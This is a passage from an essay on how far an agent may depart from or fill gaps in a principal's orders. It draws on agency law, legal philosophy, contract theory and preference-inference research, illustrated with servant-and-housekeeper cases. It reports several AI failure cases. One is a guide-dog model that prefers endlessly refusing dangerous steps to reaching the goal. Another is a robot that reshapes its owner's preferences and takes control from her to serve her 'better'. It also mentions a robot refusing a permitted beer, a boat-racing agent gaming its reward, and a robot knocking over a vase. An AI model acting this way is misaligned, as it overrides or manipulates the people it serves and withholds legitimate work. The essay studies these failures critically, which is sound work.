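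This case is much easier than the oxtail because the dog does not need to infer the handler's deeper wishes. Nobody doubts that the handler wants to avoid the traffic. But Hornig and Mirsky identify a problem they call a safety trap. In some places no safe step leads to the goal, and the dog can keep earning points there by refusing one dangerous step after another. The dog would rather be in such a place than reach the goal, because it earns points for preventing harm and none for getting anywhere. The model also assumes that the dog never misjudges a hazard.

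### Wants and mistakes that look the same

To correct the housekeeper's choice of meat, the servant has to distinguish what she wants from her mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that he cannot do this from her behaviour alone, however much of it he sees. They treat behaviour as the product of a hidden reward function, which describes how much she wants each outcome, and a hidden planner, which turns those wants into actions, biases included. They generously assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation.

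The simplest case compares a perfect maximiser of some goal with a perfect minimiser of its opposite.

| | Value of shin | Value of brisket | Value of oxtail | How she chooses | What she orders | What would serve her best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible housekeeper | 3 | 2 | 1 | Highest value | Shin | Shin |
| Perverse housekeeper | −3 | −2 | −1 | Lowest value | Shin | Oxtail |

If the butcher runs out of shin, both women order brisket. Asking them what they want doesn't help, because an answer is behaviour too. The perverse housekeeper chooses her answers as badly as she chooses her meat, so she also says she would like shin. The servant can therefore predict perfectly what either woman would do without knowing which of them he works for.

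Any wants, not just wants with their signs reversed, can fit the observed behaviour, because a planner could ignore the wants and produce that behaviour anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that if an agent assumes nothing, then whatever it does, there are some wants for which its shortfall is at least half of the worst possible.

When two theories fit the facts equally well, scientists often choose the simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory. Adding two minus signs to a program for the sensible housekeeper turns it into a program for the perverse one, so this test hardly distinguishes them.

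It may also favour false theories over the true one. Any full theory of the housekeeper must reproduce all her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does only that. Adding a few symbols turns that program into a theory that she wants nothing and just acts that way, or that she wants exactly whatever she does. The true theory needs more detail because it has to identify her mistakes. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true theory would have to include such details for every bias.

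The theory that she wants whatever she does implies that no order is ever a mistake, so the servant should always obey. The theory that she wants nothing implies that it doesn't matter what he does.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge two weak points in the argument. First, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true theory was very short. They rule this out by considering only languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. Second, they argue but do not prove that the true theory is more complicated than the false ones. The point about minus signs doesn't depend on this second claim.

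Knowing how a person reasons might help an observer infer what they want. In another of their examples, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker with a strong hand that only four tens could beat. She may want his money and think he is unlikely to have four tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confident manner that he has them. If she decided by calculating the odds, she wanted the money, but if she decided by studying Bob, she wanted to flatter him. Even an observer who could read her thoughts, though, would still have to know what each thought represented.

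People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation alone. For example, a servant who sees the housekeeper burn her hand on a pan assumes that she didn't want to, and he doesn't need proof to be competent at his job, though he has none.

### What added assumptions can do

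Even an observer who assumes that people choose sensibly cannot infer all their wants and beliefs, and how patient they are, from behaviour alone. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the number of unknowns with the number of facts. If a person faces two situations with two possible actions in each, an observer can learn two numbers from her behaviour, which are how often she takes the first action in each situation. Her wants, her beliefs about what will follow and her patience together involve eleven unknown numbers.

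Economists fill the gap with assumptions, for example that she knows the true odds and that they know how patient she is. They must also assume something about her wants, such as how much she values one particular action in each situation. Without such an assumption, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, many sets of wants fit her behaviour equally well. For instance, if she gained extra pleasure on arriving in a situation and lost it on leaving, with an allowance for the delay, she would do nothing differently. If economists make the wrong assumption about her wants, their model may still fit her past behaviour perfectly but wrongly predict what she will do when circumstances change.

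Some of the assumptions are quite plausible. Researchers have worked out what professional tennis players believe about their own serves by assuming the players want to win. An observer can also work out what a sensible person wants, up to a constant, by watching her in two sufficiently different environments. This method would not identify the perverse housekeeper, because she is equally perverse in every environment.

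*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) goes further and infers both what players want and how careless they are, in one class of competitive games. The inference requires that the scale of the wants is known and that two other conditions hold. The scale must be known because a player who cared twice as much and was twice as careless would behave the same as before.

Another approach is to assume a limit on how badly people choose. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) consider several people who imperfectly pursue the same goal. Suppose the housekeeper, the cook and the butler all shop for the same household, and the servant knows roughly how far each can fall short of the best choice. Each shopper's behaviour then rules out some of the things the household might want. Kim and colleagues prove that enough different shoppers can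 narrow the possibilities down to the right ones, even if none of them shops well. But if the servant overestimates how well someone shops, he may rule out what the household actually wants.

Schwarzer and colleagues train a system on examples of behaviour for which the goal is already known, so it learns to infer goals without needing a description of people's mistakes. In robotics tasks, it could do this even from very bad demonstrations, as far as the demonstrations contained the information. But somebody has to supply the known goals, and the people it later observes must behave like those in the examples.

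More of the same evidence cannot replace such assumptions, as *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same records but call for different actions. An agent that relies only on the records has the same chance of choosing each action in both worlds. Its chances of choosing correctly in the two worlds therefore add up to at most one, so in at least one of them it is right no more than half the time. The proof applies to an agent that only observes. If the answer to some question would differ between the two worlds, an agent can tell them apart by asking it.

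These results matter more for correcting an order than for filling a gap in one. A servant filling a gap mainly has to predict what the housekeeper would choose, and the sensible and perverse housekeepers choose alike. But to correct her, he has to decide that her choice was a mistake, which her behaviour can't show. This suggests that a departure is easier to justify if he can predict that she would withdraw the order once she knew what he knows, as the guide dog's handler would. If he expects her to insist on shin and still thinks she really wants oxtail, he is relying entirely on his own view of what counts as a mistake.

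He also must not manufacture her approval. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine an agent that can change what people want. Say a robot is 99 per cent sure that only the housekeeper's present tastes count, and sees a 1 per cent chance that tastes it has implanted count as well. Leaving her alone is worth 10 in either case. Making her love turnips is worth 9.95 by her present tastes and 20 by her new ones, for an expected value of about 10.05, so the robot makes her love turnips. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of result the darker side of Milli and colleagues' argument. If a robot should disobey an irrational person to serve her preferences better, it may also serve them better by taking control away from her.

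### Does an order end the argument?

So far, the servant has weighed the order alongside other evidence of what the housekeeper wants. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that this misunderstands authority. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) and later work, he argued that an authoritative order replaces the subordinate's own weighing of reasons. If two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, they can't treat the decision as one more argument, because the arbitrator has already weighed the arguments on their behalf. In Raz's view, authority is normally justified when following it helps people act on the reasons that apply to them better than they would by judging for themselves.

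A servant's reasons for acting are largely the housekeeper's wishes, which she usually knows better than he does. If she weighed oxtail against shin before ordering shin, he counts her fondness for oxtail twice when he sets it against her order. Milli and colleagues' best robot obeys every order only if the human never errs, but Raz's argument doesn't require an infallible authority. If the housekeeper is wrong one week in four, and the servant would be wrong one week in three because he lacks a fact she knows, he still does better by following her orders.

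Raz also distinguished clear mistakes from great ones. If only one of thirty numbers has a fraction and their total does not, anyone can see that the sum is wrong, though perhaps only slightly. Another sum may be off by thousands, and nobody can tell without adding it up again. A subordinate could disregard clear mistakes without redoing the authority's work, but he would have to redo it to find great mistakes that are hidden. Raz did not commit himself on whether authority has an exception for clear mistakes. The exception seems sensible for an agent, and it would cover an order to shop at three in the morning but not an order for shin.

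Frederick Schauer, in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), held that a rule can have force without excluding every other reason. A person may follow it when doing so gives a slightly worse result, and break it when following it would be terrible. Greenawalt's remark that an instruction adds weight to a duty suggests a similar view. Suppose a servant is ordered to buy shin but is 90 per cent sure that he should buy oxtail. Buying oxtail would bring a gain of 10 if he is right and a loss of 20 if he is wrong, so departing from the order is worth 9 − 2, or 7, on average. If the order itself has a weight of 5, he should buy oxtail, and if it has a weight of 10, he should buy shin. Raz would say that the servant shouldn't weigh the order against the expected gain in this way.

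The servant's 90 per cent may also be too high. If servants who feel that sure are right only 60 per cent of the time, departing from the order loses 2 on average, even before the servant takes the order itself into account. Schauer saw that this puts the person giving an order and the person receiving it in different positions. A housekeeper may have good reason to insist that all her servants obey, although each servant, going by his own beliefs, has good reason not to.

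Schauer's view seems better for emergencies. A servant told to stay in the kitchen should leave if it catches fire, and it would be strange to say that the order barred him from considering the fire. Raz's view comes closer to what most people expect of a servant when the order concerns a choice of meat. Even if the servant would choose better than the housekeeper, he also has a reason to obey because the dinner is hers and she is entitled to choose badly.

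In *Legality* (2011), the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro treats law as a kind of plan and argues that people's freedom in interpreting a plan should match how much its makers trust them. This offers a way to decide how much weight an order should have. Someone who tells a servant to "get something nice" trusts his judgment. If she instead specifies the cut, the weight, the shop and the price, she has tried to do without his judgment, and a servant who looks past those details to her deeper purpose takes over a decision she deliberately kept for herself.

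On Shapiro's view, the servant should go by the trust shown in the plan, not by how far he trusts himself. This prevents a confident agent from giving itself more discretion, but it also restricts a good agent whose principal underrates it. A detailed order can also mislead the servant about how much he is trusted. A housekeeper may write a long order because the servant is new, or because her sister is coming and she cares about the dinner more than usual. A servant who has worked for her for years can probably tell which.

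### Good motives and unlawful orders

Good motives do little to excuse an agent under agency law. On DeMott's classification, a servant who buys oxtail out of devotion to his employer has not been disloyal, but he has broken a duty of performance if he knew she wanted shin. Unless she ratifies the purchase, he bears the risk, like the menagerie owner's agent with the mare. DeMott's point that only the principal can assess how best to further her own interests applies to the servant as much as to the jockey with a side payment.

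He could instead say what he thinks and leave the decision to her. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) proposes something similar for robots, where the user could override an objection and make the machine carry out the command. In one example, a robot refuses to fetch a beer because its owner is an alcoholic. An override suits this case fairly well, since the robot has put its view of what is good for the owner ahead of the owner's own choice.

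An override does not suit every refusal. In another example from the same work, a passenger tells a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn because it is quicker, and the taxi refuses even though nobody is watching. The passenger wants the U-turn, and the taxi has not inferred otherwise. It would have the same reason to refuse if it could read the passenger's mind.

Refusing an unlawful order is therefore different from departing from an order because of an inference. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, an agent has a duty to comply only with lawful instructions, so refusing an unlawful one breaks no duty to the principal. Some orders are so plainly unlawful that obeying them is no excuse, as with any order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court. Other people's needs can also justify a refusal without any inference about what the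 principal wants. If a patient asks a nurse robot for water, the robot may leave to help someone whose heart is failing, even if the patient objects.

### What she says, what she wants and what is good for her

Gabriel's list of things an AI system might follow shows where departures from an order begin. He illustrates the danger of following instructions too literally with King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. Similarly, a system trained to score points in a boat-racing game kept circling to collect them and never finished the race. Following the speaker's intention avoids such results, but it gives the servant no reason to buy oxtail, because the housekeeper said shin and meant it.

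He finds a reason only if he goes further down the list, to what her leftovers reveal, what she would want if she were better informed, or what is good for her. Gabriel asks what an agent should do when the principal lacks important information, reasons badly, or tries to harm herself or others. When she lacks information, the agent can often just give it to her. Bad reasoning is harder to deal with, because the agent has to judge that it is bad, and she may disagree when he tells her.

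Gabriel also doubts that a machine could settle such questions by studying what people do. People can be mistaken, so somebody has to decide whose behaviour the machine should learn from and what counts as good conduct. Armstrong and Mindermann reach much the same conclusion mathematically. Both papers connect it to the philosophical point that facts about what people do don't establish what anyone ought to do.

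AI developers take a position on this in the standards they publish for their models. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. They should consider the user's underlying goals and unstated standards, but respect her right to make decisions that are hers to make. If a model disagrees with how she wants something done, it can say so but should then generally do it her way. In its Model Spec, OpenAI likewise asks models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. They may point out that a request seems to conflict with the user's broader goals, but should leave the final decision to her. A model that followed either document would mention the oxtail but buy the shin. Both documents set separate limits on harmful requests.

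## What binds an agent in a case the principal never considered?

The housekeeper who ordered shin had made a decision, but an agent often has to act in a situation the principal never considered, where there is no decision to follow or override. Aristotle gave the best-known early answer to this problem, although he was thinking of people who apply laws.

### What the maker of the rule would have said

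In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that laws are general, but that on some matters no general statement is correct in every case. The lawmaker writes what holds for the most part, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. Neither he nor the law is at fault, because the error comes from the nature of practical affairs. When the general wording gives the wrong result in a particular case, it is right to fill the gap by ruling as the lawmaker would have if he had been there and known about the case. Aristotle calls this equity, and compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of the stone.

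To appeal to hypothetical intent, one has to work out what the legislator would have decided about a case he never considered. That takes evidence of his purpose, of what he provided in the most similar cases, and of how this case differs from the ones he had in mind. It also takes some evidence of how he ranked his aims. In H. L. A. Hart's example, the people who banned vehicles from a park wanted quiet, but a park keeper can't tell from that how much quiet they would have given up to allow a child's toy car.

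Aristotle's formula doesn't specify what sort of legislator to imagine. A mean-spirited one might have insisted on his rule even if he had been present. Aristotle says that the equitable result is just, and better than the law it corrects, which suggests that he had a good legislator in mind. An agent can't make that assumption about his principal. When he buys food for dinner, he has to ask what his own housekeeper would say, because a wise housekeeper might choose something that his wouldn't.

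### The shop burns down

At a conference of linguists and legal scholars, Eskridge told a longer version of Lieber's soupmeat story, which Greenawalt then analysed stage by stage. In Eskridge's version, the employer, Georgia, goes away for a long time and leaves Kent to run the house and look after her children. One of her instructions is to fetch soupmeat from Store X every Monday.

For several weeks Kent does that. Then he finds that Store X has burned down. He can't reach Georgia during the errand, so he goes to Store Y. He can still infer almost everything she wanted. She wants the usual beef, on a Monday, from a shop as much like Store X as he can find. Greenawalt has no doubt that Kent is being as faithful as he can, because an agent can still follow the rest of an instruction when one of its details becomes impossible.

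The choice is harder if there is also a Store Z. Kent is fairly sure that Georgia would prefer Store Y, because it is a pleasant place and that gives her confidence in its meat, but he thinks the meat at Store Z is better.

How far her preference binds Kent depends partly on how he knows about it. Suppose she has always sent him to Store Y when Store X was closed. He might take "Store X" as shorthand for "Store X, or Store Y if X is closed", which she expects him to remember. Her instruction would then support Store Y almost as strongly as Store X. Or he might conclude that she wasn't thinking of other stores when she left. Her earlier remarks would still carry great weight, but if he went to Store Z, he could truthfully say he hadn't disobeyed her.

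If Kent's principal has never mentioned either store, he has to guess what she wants. She may have preferred Store Y without saying so, or she may never have compared the two, and he often can't tell which. Greenawalt says Kent would only be failing to carry out her unexpressed or hypothetical wishes if he went to Store Z, and these usually count for less than wishes she has expressed.

So even a preference Kent can infer with near certainty may not settle what he should do. Recoverable intent can still be the limit of his duty, since he can recover more than one of her wishes here. She wants good meat, and she would pick Store Y because she thinks its meat is good. If Kent knows she is wrong about that, he has to choose between her aim and her likely choice of means.

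### Who knows more about meat?

Greenawalt thinks the choice also depends on how confident Kent is, how big the difference in quality is, and which of the two they both consider the better judge. If the difference is trivial, Kent may do what Georgia would prefer. If it is large, he has more reason to follow his own judgment, unless he thinks she would see a large difference in the opposite direction.

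Greenawalt considers whether the employer or the worker is the better judge. He recalls a summer job on clay tennis courts, working under a professional, and a weekend of menial work in a friend's family's greenhouse. In both places, everyone knew he had no basis for trusting his own opinion. A worker in that position should do whatever he thinks the boss would want. But wealthy parents may once have regarded tutors and governesses as the experts, and many suburban homeowners now regard their gardeners that way. The employer can still decide anything she likes, but where she hasn't, both sides expect the expert to use his own judgment.

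If Georgia and Kent both understand that the choice of shop is normally Kent's, a guess about what she would prefer has little weight, and even an earlier remark in favour of Store Y doesn't settle where he should shop. His discretion depends on that shared understanding, so he can't acquire it just by being sure that he knows more about meat.

The same understanding affects vague instructions. Suppose Georgia tells Kent to buy meat that is "reasonably priced". If she has often shopped with him and told him which prices she finds unreasonable, the phrase may be shorthand for a list of prices. If she has always added that he knows best when quality is worth paying for, her opinions about prices don't bind him. Most employers fall somewhere in between. If Georgia does too, Kent has some latitude, but he can't pay twice what she considers reasonable just because a joint looks especially good.

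An employer and employee can disagree about their roles. Greenawalt suggests that a doctor, lawyer, nanny or actor may regard some independence as part of the job, so that a client can't remove it by saying "Do whatever you think I probably want". This argument is less convincing for agents in the legal sense, because a request to follow the principal's probable wishes seems to be an instruction like any other. A lawyer who objects to working that way can say so or resign.

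In one variation, Kent also has a personal reason to favour Store Z, because his cousin owns it. Greenawalt thinks Kent could properly let this decide a close choice if Georgia doesn't mind such favours and the household doesn't suffer. Courts applying agency law would be more suspicious, as they were of the jockey who stood to gain from a gambler, and Kent should at least tell Georgia about the cousin. A side interest is especially dangerous when the instructions don't cover the case, because no one can check his choice against them.

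### A letter and a ration book

Some months later Georgia writes to Kent. She has read that children with high cholesterol have health problems later in life, and she asks him to buy plenty of apples, bran and oranges. Kent then learns from the butcher that soupmeat has more cholesterol than anything else in the shop, and he starts buying chicken for the soup instead.

The letter doesn't forbid beef, and Kent could buy it along with the fruit. But he now knows more about what Georgia wants. Greenawalt sees two reasons not to give up the beef. Georgia could have cancelled it and didn't, and beef soup might be nourishing enough to outweigh the cholesterol. Before giving it up, Kent therefore has to satisfy himself that Georgia didn't cancel the beef because she didn't know about it or didn't think to review the whole diet, and that chicken soup is about as good for the children.

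Kent could not have gone to Store X after the fire, but he could still buy beef. Greenawalt is therefore less willing to say that Kent is complying with the original order, and would say that he is following its spirit. In an intermediate case, Store X might have stayed open but gone downhill under new managers. Kent could still shop there, but it would no longer be the shop his principal meant.

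Kent's switch to chicken is fairly easy to defend, because he can predict that Georgia would withdraw the order for beef if she knew what the butcher had told him. But if she can write to him, he can presumably write back. Greenawalt doesn't discuss this, but it seems best for Kent to buy chicken on Monday and write to her the same evening. If she wants beef after all, the children will have gone without it for only a few weeks.

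Next, war or famine leads the city to ration food. Kent decides that meat is now an extravagance and spends the family's coupons on other filling food for the children. Greenawalt thinks the soupmeat order has lost its force, because Kent would be buying the same food if Georgia had never given it. The order still made a difference while he was buying chicken, since without it he might rarely have put meat in the soup. The only intent he can now recover is that she wants her children properly fed, which he would have assumed of any parent. The loss may be temporary, though, and he should go back to buying chicken when rationing ends.

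Evidence of a principal's intent also weakens over time. Greenawalt imagines parents who leave for India, or who die after giving instructions about their children. Kent might still follow a specific instruction where nothing has changed. But parents revise their aims as they watch their children grow, and Georgia isn't there to revise hers. Kent's guesses about her wishes become less reliable as he learns more about the children. Greenawalt adds that Kent will increasingly see their upbringing as his own responsibility, and that Georgia may come to feel she has less right to direct it.

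Kent could ask what Georgia would want if she had stayed and learned everything he has learned. But the more of his experience he imagines her having, the less likely her answer is to differ from his. At some point he is no longer inferring her wishes, and it would be more honest to call the decision his own.

### Giving the reason with the order

Georgia helped Kent by explaining in her letter why she wanted the apples and bran. Armies try to give subordinates this kind of explanation before anything goes wrong.

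DeMott describes a patrol that meets an unguarded enemy general. Suppose its orders were to find out whether a bridge was still standing and to return unseen. The officer who sent it never considered that it might meet a general, and the patrol can't radio him without revealing itself. Capturing the general may be the greatest success of the campaign, but it may also warn the enemy that someone is interested in the bridge.

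The US Marine Corps manual *Warfighting* (1997) divides a mission into a task and the reason for it, called the intent, and treats the intent as more important. Events can make the task pointless, but the intent usually lasts longer and can still guide the people carrying out the mission. The US Army's manual *Mission Command* (2019) asks a commander to state an operation's purpose, its key tasks, and the situation that should exist at the end. Subordinates should follow their orders until the orders no longer suit the situation, for example when an unexpected opportunity appears. They should then act on their own initiative within the commander's intent and report when they can.

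If the patrol's commander had added that the army meant to surprise the enemy by crossing the bridge at dawn, the patrol should probably leave the general alone. If he had said he wanted to throw the enemy's command into confusion, and that scouting the bridge was one way to prepare for that, they should probably seize the general. In either case he never considered the general, but his stated purpose is evidence of how he would have decided.

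A stated purpose can also have gaps. Capturing the general might end the war, which would matter more than any bridge. This is one reason American doctrine expects subordinates to understand the intent of the commander two levels above them as well as their immediate superior's.

### Why people leave gaps on purpose

Contracts can have gaps because the parties lack foresight, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also list several reasons why the parties might leave gaps deliberately. A complicated contract can be costlier to enforce, because it gives the parties more to dispute and the court more to get wrong. The parties may choose not to cover every contingency because investigating them all would be wasteful, and each would do it partly to avoid losing money to the other. They may also expect a court to fill a gap later, when it will have better information than they do now.

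Shavell (2006), in *On the Writing and the Interpretation of Contracts*, examines how the prospect of interpretation affects the way people write contracts. Someone renovating a kitchen might order an oak floor without listing any exceptions. In perhaps three cases in a hundred she wouldn't want oak, for instance because a shortage has delayed it by six months. She might then prefer maple, and a court could guess this from her order, since a person who asks for oak probably wants some kind of hardwood rather than tiles.

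Shavell's numerical example shows why the customer might leave out the exception. Two of the example's materials are called oak and maple here. Things go normally 80 per cent of the time, and there is a problem the other 20 per cent. Each clause in the contract costs 2 to write. The payoffs are the joint gains to the customer and the builder.

| | Normal conditions (80%) | A problem (20%) |
|---|---|---|
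| Oak | 22 | 8 |
| Maple | 18 | 12 |

The ideal contract would require oak normally and maple if there is a problem. It would give an average of 0.8 × 22 + 0.2 × 12, or 20, but its two clauses cost 4, which leaves 16. A contract that always requires oak gives an average of 0.8 × 22 + 0.2 × 8, or 19.2, and costs 2, which leaves 17.2. The parties are better off writing the simpler contract, even though they know it will be wrong a fifth of the time.

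If the parties could rely on a court to read "oak" as "oak, or maple if there is a problem", they would get the ideal result for the price of one clause, leaving 18. Shavell proves that there is always some method of interpretation that is better than enforcing contracts exactly as written. The court can pick any clause that some parties would write and fill gaps on that point with what the clause would have provided. Those parties can then leave the clause out and save the cost of writing it, while everyone else can carry on as before. The proof assumes that interpretation costs nothing and that the parties know in advance how the court will interpret their contract.

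Some customers want oak whatever happens, perhaps to match the floor next door. Shavell therefore thinks parties should have an "I really mean it" option, which would oblige the court to enforce a clause as written.

A housekeeper with a competent servant can write "soupmeat" and leave out the eight points that Lieber listed. Her brevity is a sign that she trusts him to interpret the order, and he would misunderstand her if he thought she didn't care about the rest. But she can rely on this only if she can predict how he will fill the gaps. If his inferences always surprised her, she would have to write longer orders, even if he were brilliant.

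### What most people want, or what these people want

A default rule fills a gap unless the parties have said otherwise. Shavell shows that the best default isn't always the rule most people would have written for themselves, though that rule is a natural choice.

Suppose that one week in ten the butcher has no beef, and that 70 households in 100 would then want mutton and the other 30 chicken. Getting mutton instead of chicken is worth 1 to each of the 70. The 30 care more, and getting chicken instead of mutton is worth 5 to each of them. Let *q* be the share who want mutton, *p* the chance of a week without beef, *r* and *y* the values of getting mutton and chicken to those who want them, and *a* the cost of adding a line to the order. Shavell's condition for making mutton the default is:

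*q* × min(*pr*, *a*) > (1 − *q*) × min(*py*, *a*)

Each side of the condition is what a group loses if the default goes against it. Its members can accept the wrong meat or write an extra line, and they will choose the smaller loss.

If the extra line costs 0.05, every household that wants the other meat will write it. A mutton default then costs the 30 households 1.5 in total, and a chicken default costs the 70 households 3.5, so the majority's choice is better. If the line costs 1, nobody will write it. A mutton default then costs the 30 households 15, but a chicken default costs the 70 only 7, so the minority's choice is better.

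Courts may find it hard to notice that they have chosen the wrong default. If instructions are easy to write and the default is chicken, the 70 households that want mutton will all say so in their instructions. Only households that want chicken will leave a gap, and they will all be content with how the court fills it.

Alternatively, a court can ask what these particular parties would have chosen, looking at their negotiations, their past dealings and the practice of their trade. Shavell finds that parties who can present such evidence need fewer specific terms, but thinks the parties, not the court, should decide whether presenting it is worth the expense. General rules need little evidence. Schwartz and Scott, in *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project*, point out that a court can apply the market damages rule to almost any sale of goods if it knows the contract price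 and the market price. They argue that many parties will accept courts' rules only if those rules work in very different trades.

Some gaps also have no answer that is best for the parties jointly. If a contract omits the price, each extra pound for the seller is a pound less for the buyer. Ben-Shahar (2009), in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, argues that a court trying to imitate the bargain the parties would have made must then consider which of them had more bargaining power, and examines the case for filling such gaps in the stronger party's favour.

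An agent who fills a gap in his orders is usually trying to do what his principal would have chosen, and he often has good evidence of what that is. When he knows nothing particular about her, as a servant might on his first day, he falls back on what most people want. He should not fill the gap with the terms the two of them would have reached by bargaining. If Georgia forgot to tell her agent Kent how much he could spend on his own meals, it would be disloyal of him to work out the most he could have got her to agree to.

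### A rule that neither side would choose

In 1989 the law professor Ian Ayres and the economist Robert Gertner proposed a third way to fill gaps in contracts. A court can choose a term that at least one party dislikes, so that this party has a reason to speak up and replace it. *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (Boardman, 2013) explains that the threat of such a "penalty default" is supposed to make parties reveal information to each other or to the courts.

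The main example is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case of 1854. A crankshaft broke at a mill in Gloucester, and the owners sent it by carrier to serve as the pattern for a new one. The carrier delivered it late, which kept the mill idle for longer, and the owners sued for their lost profits. The Court of Exchequer held that they could not recover those profits, because such a loss wasn't a natural result of late delivery and they hadn't told the carrier about the circumstances that made it likely.

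Some invented figures show why this might be a good rule. Out of 100 millers, 80 would lose £5 from a delay and 20 would lose £100. One delivery in ten is late unless the carrier takes special care, which costs him £3 a delivery. Suppose first that the carrier must pay for all losses and can't tell the millers apart. He expects to pay an average of £2.40 a delivery, which is less than £3, so he takes no special care and adds £2.40 to everybody's bill. The 20 millers with most at stake therefore each face an expected loss of £10 that £3 would have prevented. The carrier compensates them, but an average of £7 is still wasted on each of their deliveries.

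Now suppose a miller who says nothing can recover only £5. The 20 millers each face an expected loss of £9.50 that they cannot recover, so they tell the carrier and pay him £3 to take care. The other 80 say nothing, and their bills rise by only 50p.

The result depends on how much trouble it is for the millers to describe their business. If it were almost none, the 80 with little to lose would have said so under the first rule to get a lower price, and the carrier would have known that the silent ones needed special care. The rule in *Hadley* would then only reduce the number who have to speak from 80 to 20, and it would also be the rule most millers would have chosen. This makes it harder to say whether it is a penalty default at all. Boardman reports that leading scholars have argued over which rules qualify, if any do. The millers with the most at stake might also keep quiet if they thought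 a carrier with no competitors would charge them far more than £3 once he knew how desperate they were.

The rule in *Ireland v. Livingston* similarly gives principals a good reason to write clearly, because they have to accept an honest agent's reading of an ambiguous order. But the rule is a way for courts to decide who bears a loss, and it would be a poor guide for an agent deciding how to act. Kent, for example, would not be performing faithfully if he sent the children to bed hungry to teach Georgia to leave fuller instructions.

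### The vase in the way

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that gap-filling by courts is only a small part of what makes incomplete contracts work. They borrow an example from AI safety research in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and gets a reward for each box it delivers. Later, somebody puts a vase of water in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over.

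A person paid by the box, under a contract that didn't mention vases either, would walk round the vase. She might have to pay for the breakage, lose her job or get a bad reputation, and she would probably feel guilty or incompetent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe this as an implied term of her contract, one that comes from the law and social norms around it. Both sides are willing to sign an incomplete contract because they know that law and norms will fill the gaps. The employer needn't list every fragile object, and the worker knows that the implied terms will be reasonable and won't, for instance, require her to finish the job if he has locked her out.

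A rule against breaking vases or disturbing things wouldn't be enough for a robot carrying boxes. The boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people need at once, and then nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it would anger the gods and make their injuries worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing down all of a community's norms is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They conjecture that a robust solution would instead need machines that can learn to predict what the people around them would condemn, and that count that condemnation against an action.

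They distinguish learning a norm from learning what the employer prefers. A norm is a pattern in the behaviour of a whole group, and they argue that it can't be reduced to individual preferences. Even very young children object when somebody breaks the arbitrary rules of a game they have just learned, although they can hardly have a stake in those rules.

The argument dates from 2018, and its examples are robots guided only by the reward somebody has given them. Language models have since learned a great deal about ordinary norms from human writing, including that a mover should avoid the vase. The harder problem now is probably making sure that a system acts on this knowledge when doing so conflicts with its task.

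### Whose wishes do norms express?

The mover is right to walk around the vase, but it is less clear that she does so out of fidelity to her employer's intent.

One argument that a principal intends the norms that fill gaps in her orders is that people give orders with those norms in mind. The employer didn't mention the vase because he assumed that movers don't smash things, just as the man who asked for a game assumed that nobody would teach the children to gamble. In Shavell's model, too, the parties know how the court will fill a gap when they decide to leave it, so by saying nothing they in effect choose the default that the court applies.

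But people are often unaware of the norms that fill their gaps. If Georgia had moved to a town where, unknown to her, servants customarily keep the bones from the soupmeat, Kent would have a decent excuse for keeping them, but it would be a fiction to say that she intended it. The House of Lords rejected this kind of fiction when it refused to hold a client to a custom of the tallow trade that he had never heard of. The legal scholar Richard Craswell, cited in Stone's *Democratic Defaults* (2026), argued more generally that if contracts bind people because they are promises, that doesn't tell a court how to fill the gaps, since nobody promised anything about them. A penalty default also can't express what both parties wanted, because it is meant to give one of them a term they don't want.

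Each answer seems right about some norms, and one way to tell which applies is to ask whether the principal could waive the norm. If the employer owns the vase, he can tell the mover not to worry about breaking it. The norm against breaking it is then mainly evidence of what he wants, and she should follow it because most owners want their vases intact and he has given no sign that he doesn't. Keeping the vase intact is part of his recoverable intent, though the evidence for this is weak if he comes from somewhere with other customs.

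If the vase belongs to her employer's lodger, her employer can't give her permission to break it. She would have to walk round it even if he had told her he hated it, because she owes that care to the lodger. This duty doesn't depend on what her employer wants, and it limits what she may do for him. If she doesn't know whose vase it is, she should still walk round it and ask him after she has put down the box.

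## How much discretion suits an agent with interests of its own?

A mover who walks round a vase gives up only a few seconds, but other agents would have to give up much more to serve the principal's purpose. They may use any freedom their instructions leave them for their own purposes. Economists have studied how much freedom a principal should allow such agents. The early work starts with why workers take orders.

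### The orders a worker will accept

Chester Barnard, an American telephone executive, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that authority depends on the people who receive orders, not on those who give them. A subordinate accepts an order only if he can carry it out and thinks it compatible with his own interests as a whole. But he doesn't weigh every order this way, because he has what Barnard called a zone of indifference, a range of orders he will carry out without caring much which he gets. A servant, for example, may not mind which shop he goes to but may refuse to sweep the chimney. Higher pay widens the zone, and heavier burdens narrow it.

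The American social scientist Herbert Simon adopted this idea and called it the zone of acceptance. Wikiwand's article on *Administrative Behavior* quotes him acknowledging where he got it. In his 1946 essay *The Proverbs of Administration*, Simon held that a subordinate accepts authority when he lets another person's decision guide him, whatever he thinks of its merits. Raz later made a similar point, that orders replace the subordinate's own weighing of reasons.

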